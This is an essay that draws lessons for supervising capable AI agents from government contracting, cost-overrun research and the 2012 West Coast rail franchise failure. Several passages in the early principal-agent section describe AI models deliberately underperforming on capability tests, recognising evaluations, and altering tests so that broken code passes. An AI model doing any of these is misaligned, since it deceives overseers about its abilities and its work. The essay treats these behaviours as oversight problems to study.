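# What Government Contract Oversight Teaches About Supervising More Capable AI Agents

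## The smart buyer problem and its likeness to AI oversight

Government contract oversight means deciding what a government should buy from outside suppliers, choosing those suppliers, and checking what they deliver. The suppliers often know much more about the work than the officials who pay for it. An agency can commission a fighter aircraft or a payroll system without employing anyone who could build one, but an official still has to decide whether to accept the finished product.

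People who use AI agents are increasingly in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. Someone gives it a programming job or a research problem, gets a result some hours later, and has to decide whether to rely on that result. Both the contracting official and the AI supervisor need a way to decide whether to accept work that they could not do themselves.

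Governments have had a long time to try out answers, and a lot of money depends on them. The public-policy scholar Donald Kettl told a US House subcommittee in *Contracting Fairness* (2016) that federal contracts totaled $439 billion in the 2015 fiscal year, or 37.6 percent of discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year).

### The smart buyer

For ordinary goods the problem is mild. An official who buys desktop computers does not need to understand chip design, because thousands of other customers have already tried the machines, the prices are public, and a bad manufacturer loses sales. Reformers on both the left and right have concluded from this that government should hand as much work as possible to private firms and let competition keep them honest.

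Kettl (1994), in *Sharing Power*, argued that this prescription fails for much of what government buys, because the programmes that the US government assigns to private firms usually lack the conditions that make a market competitive. Kettl's cases ranged from a federal telephone system to two extremes, the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites and the production of nuclear weapons. Nobody else buys warheads, so an official cannot look up the market price or ask another customer about their quality. Across the cases, management problems were worse in markets that were further from real competition.

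Where competition is weak, the buyer has to make the judgements that other customers would otherwise have made. Kettl calls a government that can do this a "smart buyer", meaning that it knows what it wants, can choose a supplier, and can judge what it has received. In the 2016 testimony, Kettl added that a smart buyer needs smart employees. Meeting that need is most of the difficulty in being a smart buyer.

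Steven Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, took up the phrase from Kettl's book (which first appeared in 1993) and pushed it further. Kelman had run the US Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997, and pointed out that some agencies are mostly buyers. In the early 2000s the Department of Energy spent 94 percent of its budget on contracted products and services, and the space agency NASA spent 78 percent. According to Kelman, an agency of this kind "need not know how to produce" what it buys, but it must do three things well:

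- set the requirement, which includes choosing a suitable contract and incentives;
- select the right supplier;
- administer the contract once both sides have signed it.

Government Executive's *Putting Contracting at the Core* (2001) gave the same list and advised senior executives to treat contracting as a central concern and stop leaving it to a back office.

Each task has a fairly direct equivalent in supervising an AI agent. Setting the requirement means writing the instructions or, for a developer, the training objective. Selecting the supplier means testing models and deciding which one to trust with the job. Administering the contract means watching the agent while it works and checking the result.

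Kelman's list assumes that the skills of buying are separate from the skills of making. This is clearly true of some purchases. A city can see whether the rubbish has gone from the streets without knowing how to run a fleet of lorries. But if it buys software for its emergency call centre, it can't tell by looking whether the system will fail on the busiest night of the year. To find out, it needs someone who understands such software nearly as well as the people who wrote it. The more a purchase resembles the call centre software, the less the buyer can rely on buying skills alone. Kelman also reports that the American procurement reforms of the 1990s concentrated on the first two tasks and made few changes to contract administration, the task in which officials deal with the delivered work.

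A buyer who cannot judge each case can fall back on rules. Kelman says that rules let an organisation pass on what it has learned, so officials don't each have to rediscover why competitive bidding is useful. But rules sometimes give bad results. Soviet technicians who installed missiles in Cuba in 1962 laid out the batteries in the pattern they used at home, which made it easy for American spy planes to spot weapons that the Soviets wanted to hide. Kelman thought US procurement had become too rulebound, but he also presents the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's argument that rules make sense for anyone who worries more about the worst decision than about missing the best one. Supervisors of AI agents face the same choice between fixed checks (a suite of software tests, a list of forbidden actions) and case-by-case judgement. A supervisor who understands little has the most reason to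 want fixed checks, but is also the least likely to notice when a check gives a bad result.

### What the principal cannot see

In economics, the principal is the party that delegates a task, such as a transport ministry or a person who assigns work to an AI system. The agent is the party that carries it out, such as a construction firm or the AI system. An information asymmetry exists when the agent knows things about the work or itself that the principal does not. For example, the firm knows how soft the ground is under the planned bridge, and the AI agent has a record of which tests it skipped.

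Some facts that the principal can't see predate the deal between the two sides. Economists call these facts hidden characteristics, and the problem they cause adverse selection. For example, a firm may bid for a bridge knowing that it lacks the engineers to build it. If the ministry can't tell strong firms from weak ones and offers a price suited to the average firm, the strong firms may stay away, leaving the ministry to choose among weak ones. Similarly, an AI model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities so that its developer misjudges what it can do.

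Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, concerns what the agent does after the deal. Kettl describes how the US Office of Personnel Management hired a company to carry out background checks on government employees and paid it partly by the number of clearances it approved. The company began "flushing", or certifying investigations as complete when they were not. The people it cleared included Edward Snowden, who later leaked classified documents from the National Security Agency, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The office received finished files but could not see whether the investigations had been completed. An AI agent does something similar when it is asked to repair a program and instead alters the tests so that the broken program passes.

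AI researchers call that last behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what the designers wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), places it within the principal-agent problem, with a reservation. In the usual version of that problem, the agent has motives of its own and may withhold information to serve them. The paper says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though a badly specified reward can produce the same symptoms. It also cites experiments in which leading models underperformed on purpose or recognised that they were being evaluated, which weakens the reservation.

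Whether the agent means to cheat matters because cheating and incompetence need different remedies. A fine may deter a firm that pads its invoices, but it won't help an honest firm that doesn't know how to build the bridge. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when AI agents pass work to one another, the process is too opaque for an overseer to tell incompetence from malice.

Their remedy is to delegate a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and to keep splitting any task that fails this test until the pieces pass it. They accept that open-ended research, unlike a formal proof, is hard to verify and so calls for either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Where the principal lacks the expertise to check the work, they suggest using a trusted third party. This seems right for tasks that can be split into verifiable pieces, but it's doubtful that every task can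 be. Someone could verify each experiment in a research programme and still not know whether the programme was worth pursuing.

### Who pays for an overrun

The contract itself can shift some of the burden of the buyer's ignorance. Federal contracts fall into two main types, which differ in who bears the risk that the work will cost more than expected (Manuel, 2014, *Contract Types*). A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the contractor, while a cost-reimbursement contract pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually plus a fee.

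Suppose both sides expect a system to cost $100 million, but it costs $130 million. Under a fixed price of $110 million, the contractor loses $20 million. Under cost reimbursement with a fixed fee of $10 million, if the government approves the extra spending, it pays $140 million and the contractor still collects its fee. If the government refuses, it may be left with an unfinished system, because it owes the costs whether or not the contractor completes the work. In *Contract Management* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, gave this as one reason for rating such contracts high-risk.

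A fixed price appeals to a buyer who knows little about the work, and current federal rules make it the default, but it can't cover everything. Under the rules on contract types in *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, a firm fixed price suits work that the buyer can specify clearly and price fairly at the outset. Officials may use cost reimbursement only when they cannot define the requirement well enough, or estimate the costs accurately enough, for a fixed price. So the government carries the most risk on the work it understands least. An executive order of April 30, 2026 now requires agency heads to approve large contracts that do not have a fixed price, starting at $100 million for the Department of Defense. It exempts research and development and the early development of major systems, where the buyer tends to know least.

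The choice of contract may matter less than all this rule-making suggests. When GAO analysed 21 weapon programmes, it found that the type of contract made no difference to how well they kept to their cost or schedule estimates. The sample is small, and officials choose the contract type partly by how risky a programme looks, so this is only weak evidence that contract types have no effect. The finding is better evidence that changing the payment terms cannot remove a buyer's ignorance.

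Someone who runs an AI agent is usually in the same position as a buyer with a cost-reimbursement contract. They pay for the computing the agent uses, whether or not the result is any good. A developer could offer to charge only for successful work, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as success.

### How much work people now hand to AI agents

The best-known measure of how much an AI agent can take on is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI solves with 50 percent probability.

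That length has grown quickly. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for its successor, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the figure was about a full working week for the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025, the doubling time had been slightly over six months.

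Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 12-hour estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test contains few very long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

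A time horizon also measures what agents can finish, not how much work people hand over to them. There is less evidence about actual use, but one sign comes from AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR published a heavily redacted study in November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

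For a supervisor, an agent's 50 percent success rate on week-long tasks matters as much as the length of the tasks, because someone has to tell the successes from the failures. Automatic checks can often do this for code or mathematics. Work that calls for judgement is harder to check, and agents are also worse at it. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human experts can still catch poor results on tasks like these. That protection will weaken as agents improve, and it could also weaken if people lose expertise. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who stop doing routine work will lose the skill to assess it, leaving a principal who can delegate a task but not accurately judge the outcome. The alignment researcher John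 Wentworth has raised a related worry, about clients too ignorant to notice what they are missing.

### Countermeasures and their possible AI counterparts

Governments have tried many ways to buy well despite knowing less than the seller, and AI researchers have proposed or built similar methods for most of them. The table pairs the government methods with their AI counterparts. Each pairing is a hypothesis to be tested. It could fail because the method did not work on contractors, or because it worked for a reason that does not apply to an AI agent, such as a firm's fear of bankruptcy or prosecution.

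| Countermeasure in contracting | Counterpart in AI oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Keep staff who can judge the work, and notice when they have left | Keep human supervisors skilled enough to judge an agent's output |
| Compare a cost forecast with the record of similar finished projects | Compare an agent's claims about its work with its record on similar tasks |
| Make the seller certify the facts behind its price | Make an agent disclose what it knows about its own work, and penalise false disclosure |
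| Track progress through the contractor's own cost and schedule data | Track progress through an agent's own reports and written reasoning |
| Hire a separate party to check the system during development | Have separate people or AI systems check an agent's work |
| Pay more for performance that officials judge or measure to be good | Reward an AI in training for results that people rate or tests score highly |
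| Keep a second supplier in competition with the first | Set AI systems to compete with or criticise one another |
| Pay insiders who expose fraud | Reward AI systems that report misconduct by other AI systems |
| Offer a menu of contracts, so that the seller's choice reveals its true costs (an idea from the formal theory of incentives) | Offer an AI agent choices that reveal its abilities or aims |

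## Britain's West Coast rail franchise, 2012: not noticing lost expertise

A government that wants to keep staff who can judge a supplier's work has to notice what expertise it loses when they leave. In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport chose a company to run one of the country's largest rail franchises. Seven weeks later it cancelled the decision because of errors in its own calculations. Several people who might have caught those errors had left, and the Department had stopped hiring the outside financial advisers it had relied on.

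A rail franchise gave a private company the right to run passenger trains on certain routes for a fixed period. InterCity West Coast trains ran between London and Glasgow, serving cities such as Birmingham and Manchester, and brought in £720 million in revenue in 2009-10. Virgin had run them since 1997. The Department invited four companies to bid for a new contract of more than thirteen years, and would choose mainly by how much each promised to pay the government.

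This way of choosing favoured optimistic bids. A company could win by forecasting implausible growth in passenger numbers, take its profits in the early years, and default when the largest payments fell due. Franchise companies typically had little money of their own, so the Department would have recovered little. One of the Department's main protections was a "subordinated loan facility", a sum that the bidder's parent company committed to lend if the franchise made losses. The Department required a larger loan facility for riskier bids.

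### How the Department got the loan wrong

Two investigations reconstructed what happened. Sam Laidlaw, the chief executive of the energy company Centrica, led one, published as the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012). Laidlaw also sat on the Department's board, but Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, gave a similar account from the same evidence in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

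When the Department invited bids in January 2012, it had not settled how to calculate the loan. It had no time to build a new tool, so it used the GDP Resilience Model, which its analysts had built to test a new scheme for compensating operators in a weak economy. The model tested a bid's finances against 500 possible paths for the economy and counted those on which the company would default. Officials planned to raise the loan until no more than 4.4 percent of the paths (22 of 500) ended in default.

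The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as if they already included inflation. If prices rise by 40 percent before a loss occurs, a loss of £100 million in 2010 prices takes £140 million to cover. The National Audit Office gives the example of the bidder FirstGroup, whose loan was calculated at £252 million but would have been about £355 million with inflation included.

The Department also used two different values for elasticity, which measures how strongly rail revenue responds to economic growth. It used 1.8 when it adjusted the bids for risk and 1.4 inside the model. The lower value came from newer guidance that the Department later adopted, and it may well have been the better one, but mixing the two made the loans too small for the stated target. The accountants who assisted Laidlaw estimated that with 1.8 in the model, about 30 percent of the paths would have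 ended in default at the loan sizes the Department requested.

At a committee meeting on June 27, fourteen officials set the loans and overrode the calculations. The figures before them implied no loan for Virgin and £252 million for FirstGroup, but they asked Virgin for £40 million and cut FirstGroup's requirement to £190 million. They believed they had discretion to do this, although the Department had sent bidders guidance in February that committed it to using the model. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the guidance. Laidlaw saw no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin, but the inquiry never got the full email search it had asked for.

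On August 15 the Department announced that FirstGroup had won, with promised payments worth £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin's. Virgin, which had been complaining for weeks, went to court on August 28, the day before the Department was due to sign the contract. To prepare its defence, the Department hired the accounting firm PwC, whose work revealed the error in the model. The Department cancelled the competition on October 3.

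The National Audit Office first estimated the cost at £8.9 million, excluding any refunds to the bidders. By the following February, the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put it at £50 million "at the very least" (*MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, 2013). Virgin continued to run the trains under a two-year extension (Forster, *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*, 2012).

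### Who had left, and what the reviews missed

The Department had recently been good at this work. In 2011 the National Audit Office praised the knowledge of the Department's rail staff, but warned that job cuts put its "corporate memory" at risk. Between May 2010 and May 2011 the number of staff working directly on rail fell by 20 to 30 percent. Four senior officials responsible for rail or procurement retired in December 2010, and the Department replaced only two of them. Some experienced commercial managers went to work for the bidders.

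Outside financial advisers had helped with most earlier franchise competitions. The Department was cutting its spending on consultants and ran this one without a financial adviser, though it kept its technical advisers and lawyers. Laidlaw called this "a critical point". The analysts who built the model seem to have thought their job was to supply it, and that somebody else would check whether its results made sense. Laidlaw found no record that anyone had audited the model.

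Several reviews did take place. In a "hostile review" in November 2011, experts tried to find flaws in the franchise plans but did not consider the loan. Internal auditors wanted to look at the competition, but officials persuaded them to wait and write up the lessons afterwards. In July 2012 the Major Projects Authority, a central government body, spent three days on the project and rated it green. Its reviewers were not asked to check the modelling, but the rating still reassured senior managers.

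Lost expertise explains only part of what went wrong. Within days of the June meeting, the Department's external lawyers, Eversheds, questioned whether the committee had been free to choose its own figures, but the officials they told did not formally pass the concern to their superiors. A senior subcommittee asked for reassurance on July 31 and two days later received a paper that wrongly stated that the loan amount came from the 500-path calculation. Some officials therefore knew about the improvised figures and failed to report them. The confusion over prices is a better example of missing expertise, because the officials who used the model's results did not realise that anything was wrong.

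A financial adviser would probably have found the price error if someone had asked it to check the model, but it's not obvious that anyone would have asked. PwC found the error within five weeks of the lawsuit, when it was looking at exactly the calculation in dispute. Another firm, Grant Thornton, had already used the same model for a narrower study of franchise finances. It warned that the size of the loan was very sensitive to the assumptions, but neither investigation records that it spotted the error.

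### Why the gap was hard to see from inside

The Department knew it was short of people. Its risk register listed staffing as a concern, and in March 2012 the Major Projects Authority called the franchising programme "significantly under-resourced". But the Department could know this without knowing which checks its staff had stopped making. Only an official who knew to check whether the loans were in 2010 prices could have noticed that nobody had done so, and that official could have done the check.

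*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, makes a related argument about firms. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer understands the signs of what it is missing. The paper's evidence came from American manufacturers, which tended to do more research of their own where outside knowledge was harder to absorb, and does not directly cover ministries. But the Department repeatedly received such signs in 2012, from its lawyers, Grant Thornton and Virgin, and largely failed to recognise their significance.

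The best-known evidence about individuals is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They tested Cornell students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this by arguing that people need the same skills to recognise a right answer as to produce one. In support, they found that some of the weak students, after being taught logic, became better at judging which of their earlier answers were wrong.

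Statisticians and other psychologists have objected that much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight into their own ability. Low scores partly reflect bad luck on the day, which doesn't affect students' guesses about their own standing, so the lowest scorers will on average guess too high. Most people also rate themselves above average. Together, these effects make the weakest students look very overconfident and the strongest look about right or a little modest. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) tested 929 people with methods meant to avoid this distortion, and found little sign that the less able were worse judges of themselves. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with thousands of participants. They found that chance alone fit the data less well than a model in which weak performers are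 also worse at telling whether a given answer is right.

The popular version, in which incompetent people are the most confident, is therefore doubtful. The West Coast case depends only on a weaker claim, that people who lack a skill are poor at spotting the errors it would have let them see. The logic lessons and the 2021 replication both support that claim.

### Can an ignorant client outsource alignment research?

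Some AI developers hope to hand over much of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) to AI systems. John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the client's lack of understanding. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink.

A client like this may ask for something incoherent, fail to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, or misunderstand the expert's answer. For AI, choosing an expert corresponds to choosing which behaviour to reward in training, and a person who can't tell good alignment research from bad will reward whatever looks good. Making the AI more honest or more capable does not fix this, because the fault is the client's.

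Wentworth also argues that engineers usually cope with ignorance by trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but a client who cannot tell that the work has failed cannot do this. Wentworth concludes that people who hope to delegate alignment research should learn more about alignment first, and adds that partial knowledge still helps. This advice is nearly the opposite of Kelman's view that an agency need not know how to produce what it buys.

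Critics reply that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so a client can benefit from expert work they could never have done themselves. If that were false, they add, a human who solved alignment unaided couldn't convince anyone else that the solution was right either. They also argue that non-experts work productively with experts all the time.

Clients often rely on experts whose work they can't assess, and the Department for Transport did so for years. But they rarely depend on their own judgement alone. A patient who can't assess a surgeon relies on examinations set by other surgeons, on the hospital's record and, in the last resort, on the courts. The West Coast error came to light in a similar way, because a losing rival had its own analysts and the right to sue. Alignment research on very capable systems may not have equivalent checks, since no human experts have a record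 of success at it and could set the examination.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics in 2026 offers the most favourable test of the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer confirms that each step follows from the ones before. This reduces the need for people to check the same argument repeatedly by hand, according to *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026). Some mathematicians now wait for Lean's check before they announce a result. In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster had made public three results on fluid equations and held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished.

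On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, which Alpöge had found with the AI system Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

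1. The formal statement of the theorem says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independently written checking programs.

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the results hour by hour. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and one of the independent checkers accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these tests with the help of Claude Code, made by the company whose AI had found the proof. This connection is less of a concern because the verdict comes from the checking programs, which other people wrote and anyone can run again.

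People had to carry out the first test. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The function equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … only when s has a real part greater than 1, where the sum converges, and mathematicians extend it beyond that region by other means. Suppose someone carelessly wrote a statement that covered only the region where the sum converges. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though the statement wasn't the Riemann hypothesis.

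Fortunately, Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal version of the correct statement for Mathlib more than a year before, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the theorem to suit the proof. The same article notes that, two days after the release, nobody had understood the proof.

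This counts against the broadest form of Wentworth's argument. People who don't understand a proof can still know that it is correct, and they can iterate, since Lean rejects faulty steps. But they can do this because experts put their knowledge into a short statement beforehand, and everyone agrees what that statement should be. Alignment researchers have no such statement of what it would mean for an AI system to be safe.

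The transport officials would have failed Buzzard's first test. As far as anyone has shown, the model's inflation arithmetic was correct and its figure was sound in 2010 prices. But the Department needed to know how much cash would cover the losses, and a checker that confirmed every step of the arithmetic would have passed the figure even though it didn't answer that question.

### Losing a skill to AI without noticing

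If someone still has to understand what to ask for, it matters whether people keep that understanding as AI does more of their work. Research on this is recent and patchy, but some studies have measured it carefully.

The clearest evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

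The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools, in which returning programmers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also considered them unreliable, and probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The earlier gap between believed and measured speed is still informative, but a person could misjudge their speed without losing any skill.

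A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring skill loss. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four clinics that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

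The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were also doing more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired doctors or a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall. The researchers didn't ask the doctors whether they felt less able. The doctors could have missed the change, because when they overlook an adenoma, the bowel looks healthy to them.

In a randomised experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, it averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for the group that worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor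 of AI programmers most needs. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code, although these subgroups were small and chose their own approach. The experiment shows people failing to gain a skill rather than experts losing one, but a profession that trains its juniors this way would still end up short of experts.

One academic field has begun to test for understanding directly. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, found that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, they feared talks whose authors could not answer basic questions, so for the 2027 conference they limited each author to five papers and required a 20- to 30-minute video with every submission.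 The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow expected the rule to confirm that at least one author understands the paper and to deter people who generate papers with a few prompts. Fortnow also worried that it would hurt authors who are not native English speakers. Even with the rule, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

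A recorded talk is a fairly weak test because the author can rehearse it and nobody can ask questions. The transport subcommittee had the same problem when it asked for an explanation of the loan and received a confidently worded but inaccurate paper. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but someone on the committee would have to know what to ask.

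## Cost estimates for 258 transport projects: lies or honest optimism

A buyer who doesn't know what to ask about a forecast can still check how similar past forecasts turned out. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) did this for 258 road, railway, bridge and tunnel projects worth about $90 billion in 20 countries. It found that the cost estimates were usually too low and concluded that the main reason was lying.

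Later, larger datasets support the finding that cost estimates tend to be too low. Lying is much harder to establish, although a buyer's choice of remedy depends on whether the forecasters lied.

### What the records showed

The projects were finished between 1927 and 1998. After removing inflation, the researchers compared each project's actual construction cost with the estimate decision makers had when they chose to build. If the researchers couldn't find that estimate, they used the nearest available one, which was usually later and so tends to make the overrun look smaller.

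Actual costs exceeded the estimates in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun depended on the type of project:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Average overrun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

The 258 projects were not a random sample. The researchers started with 343 projects for which they could get cost data and dropped 85 whose data were not good enough. They argued that the true overruns are probably larger than those in the sample, because managers of badly run projects have a reason to keep their records private.

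They also found no improvement over time. Neither the year of the decision to build (known for 111 projects) nor the year of completion (known for 246) made a detectable difference to the size of the overrun.

### The argument for lying

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that if forecasters were only making technical mistakes, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and would get better with practice. The data fit neither prediction. Sincere optimism could explain why the errors ran in one direction, but the researchers thought it implausible that a whole profession could stay too optimistic for 70 years without learning.

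The remaining explanation was incentives. Construction firms earn money only if a project goes ahead, and cities compete for limited national grants. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and forecasters rarely face consequences for being wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore thought the pattern was best explained by strategic misrepresentation, which means giving deliberately false estimates to win approval or money.

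Cost records can't show what a forecaster believed, so this conclusion relies on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger estimates of a project for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project went over budget, the politician blamed the planner's forecast.

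These interviews are good evidence that some forecasters lie, but they covered a small number of American transit projects and can't show how much of the 28 percent is due to lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote that they had not given final proof.

### Honest ways to be wrong in one direction

Optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect lower costs or better results than occur, is harder to dismiss than the 2002 paper suggests. People learn from feedback, but a railway may open ten years after someone estimated its cost, when that person has changed jobs. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a much larger role. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) named overconfidence among the root causes and described delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

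Low estimates can also come from unbiased forecasters. Suppose a bridge will cost $100 million whoever builds it. Five firms estimate the cost independently and bid what they estimate, and each is equally likely to arrive at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. Every firm is right on average, but the government picks the lowest bid. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one firm bids $80 million, and the lowest bid averages about $83 million. The bridge then costs about a fifth more than the winner expected, although nobody lied. With only two firms the lowest bid averages $91 million, so adding competitors makes the underestimate larger.

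Economists call this the winner's curse. It doesn't apply directly to the 258 projects, because the decision to build usually comes before contractors bid, but a similar selection happens when a government chooses which projects to fund. If ten cities honestly estimate the cost of a tram line and a ministry funds the three with the lowest estimates, it will tend to pick cities that guessed too low. The cities that guessed too high never build their trams, so their errors never enter the data.

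This selection effect is hard to distinguish from lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that road overruns may be smaller because the United States distributes most highway money by formula, while large rail and bridge projects more often have to win votes. Competition gives planners a reason to lie, but it also strengthens the selection effect, so either could explain why road overruns are smaller.

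Costs sometimes rise because the project itself changes. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) reviews a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns. Their costs grew by about 350 percent on average before construction started and by about 45 percent during it. In one case, plans to upgrade an old ski jump turned into two new jumps and a large arena.

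Flyvbjerg replies that planners know from experience that projects grow, so leaving that growth out of the estimate is itself the mistake. This seems right for costs that the original project would have needed anyway. For example, the first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out necessary changes to the surrounding roads, which cost more than the opera house. But it seems wrong for the ski jump, where people decided to buy something bigger. An overrun figure counts both cases the same way.

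### The dispute over the data

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study in unusually strong terms in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argued that "error or lie" is a false choice that doesn't fit how governments procure large projects. They also objected that the sample was unrepresentative, that overruns should be measured from the contract price, and that there was no evidence that either delusion or deception caused them.

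Flyvbjerg and colleagues made the stronger case on the size of overruns. They had enlarged the dataset to 806 projects and then to 2,062, and reported that the original results held. They also noted that one of Love's own studies had found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian projects, even though it measured from the contract price. They argued that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging a contractor, but a legislature that wants to know whether it was misled needs the figure it saw when it voted.

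Their reply about representativeness is weaker. They argued that a sample is large enough if its results are statistically significant, but significance deals with chance, not with a skewed sample. They also argued that the skew makes overruns look too small, but this rests mostly on guesses about which managers release their data.

As evidence about causes, they cited Wachs's interviews and later ones of their own, in which a planner described knowing that a budget was too low but finding it hard to tell the politicians. They also repeated the claim that honest errors would be close to random. That claim is false whenever someone selects the most attractive estimate, because of the winner's curse. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) replied that the evidence for the optimism explanation itself came from flawed methods. According to Andalib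 and Mills, researchers still disagree about the root causes.

It's well established that these estimates are predictably low. Some of the people who make them are lying, but nobody has measured what share of the overruns lying explains.

### Correcting errors and deterring lies

Flyvbjerg's main remedy is reference-class forecasting, which relies on the record of similar projects instead of a planner's view of one project. An analyst collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far each went over its estimate, and uses that distribution to adjust the new project's estimate. Suppose half of past metro lines overran by 40 percent or less, and four-fifths by 60 percent or less. A ministry with a $1 billion estimate for a new line would budget $1.4 billion for an even chance of not overspending, or $1.6 billion for an 80 percent chance.

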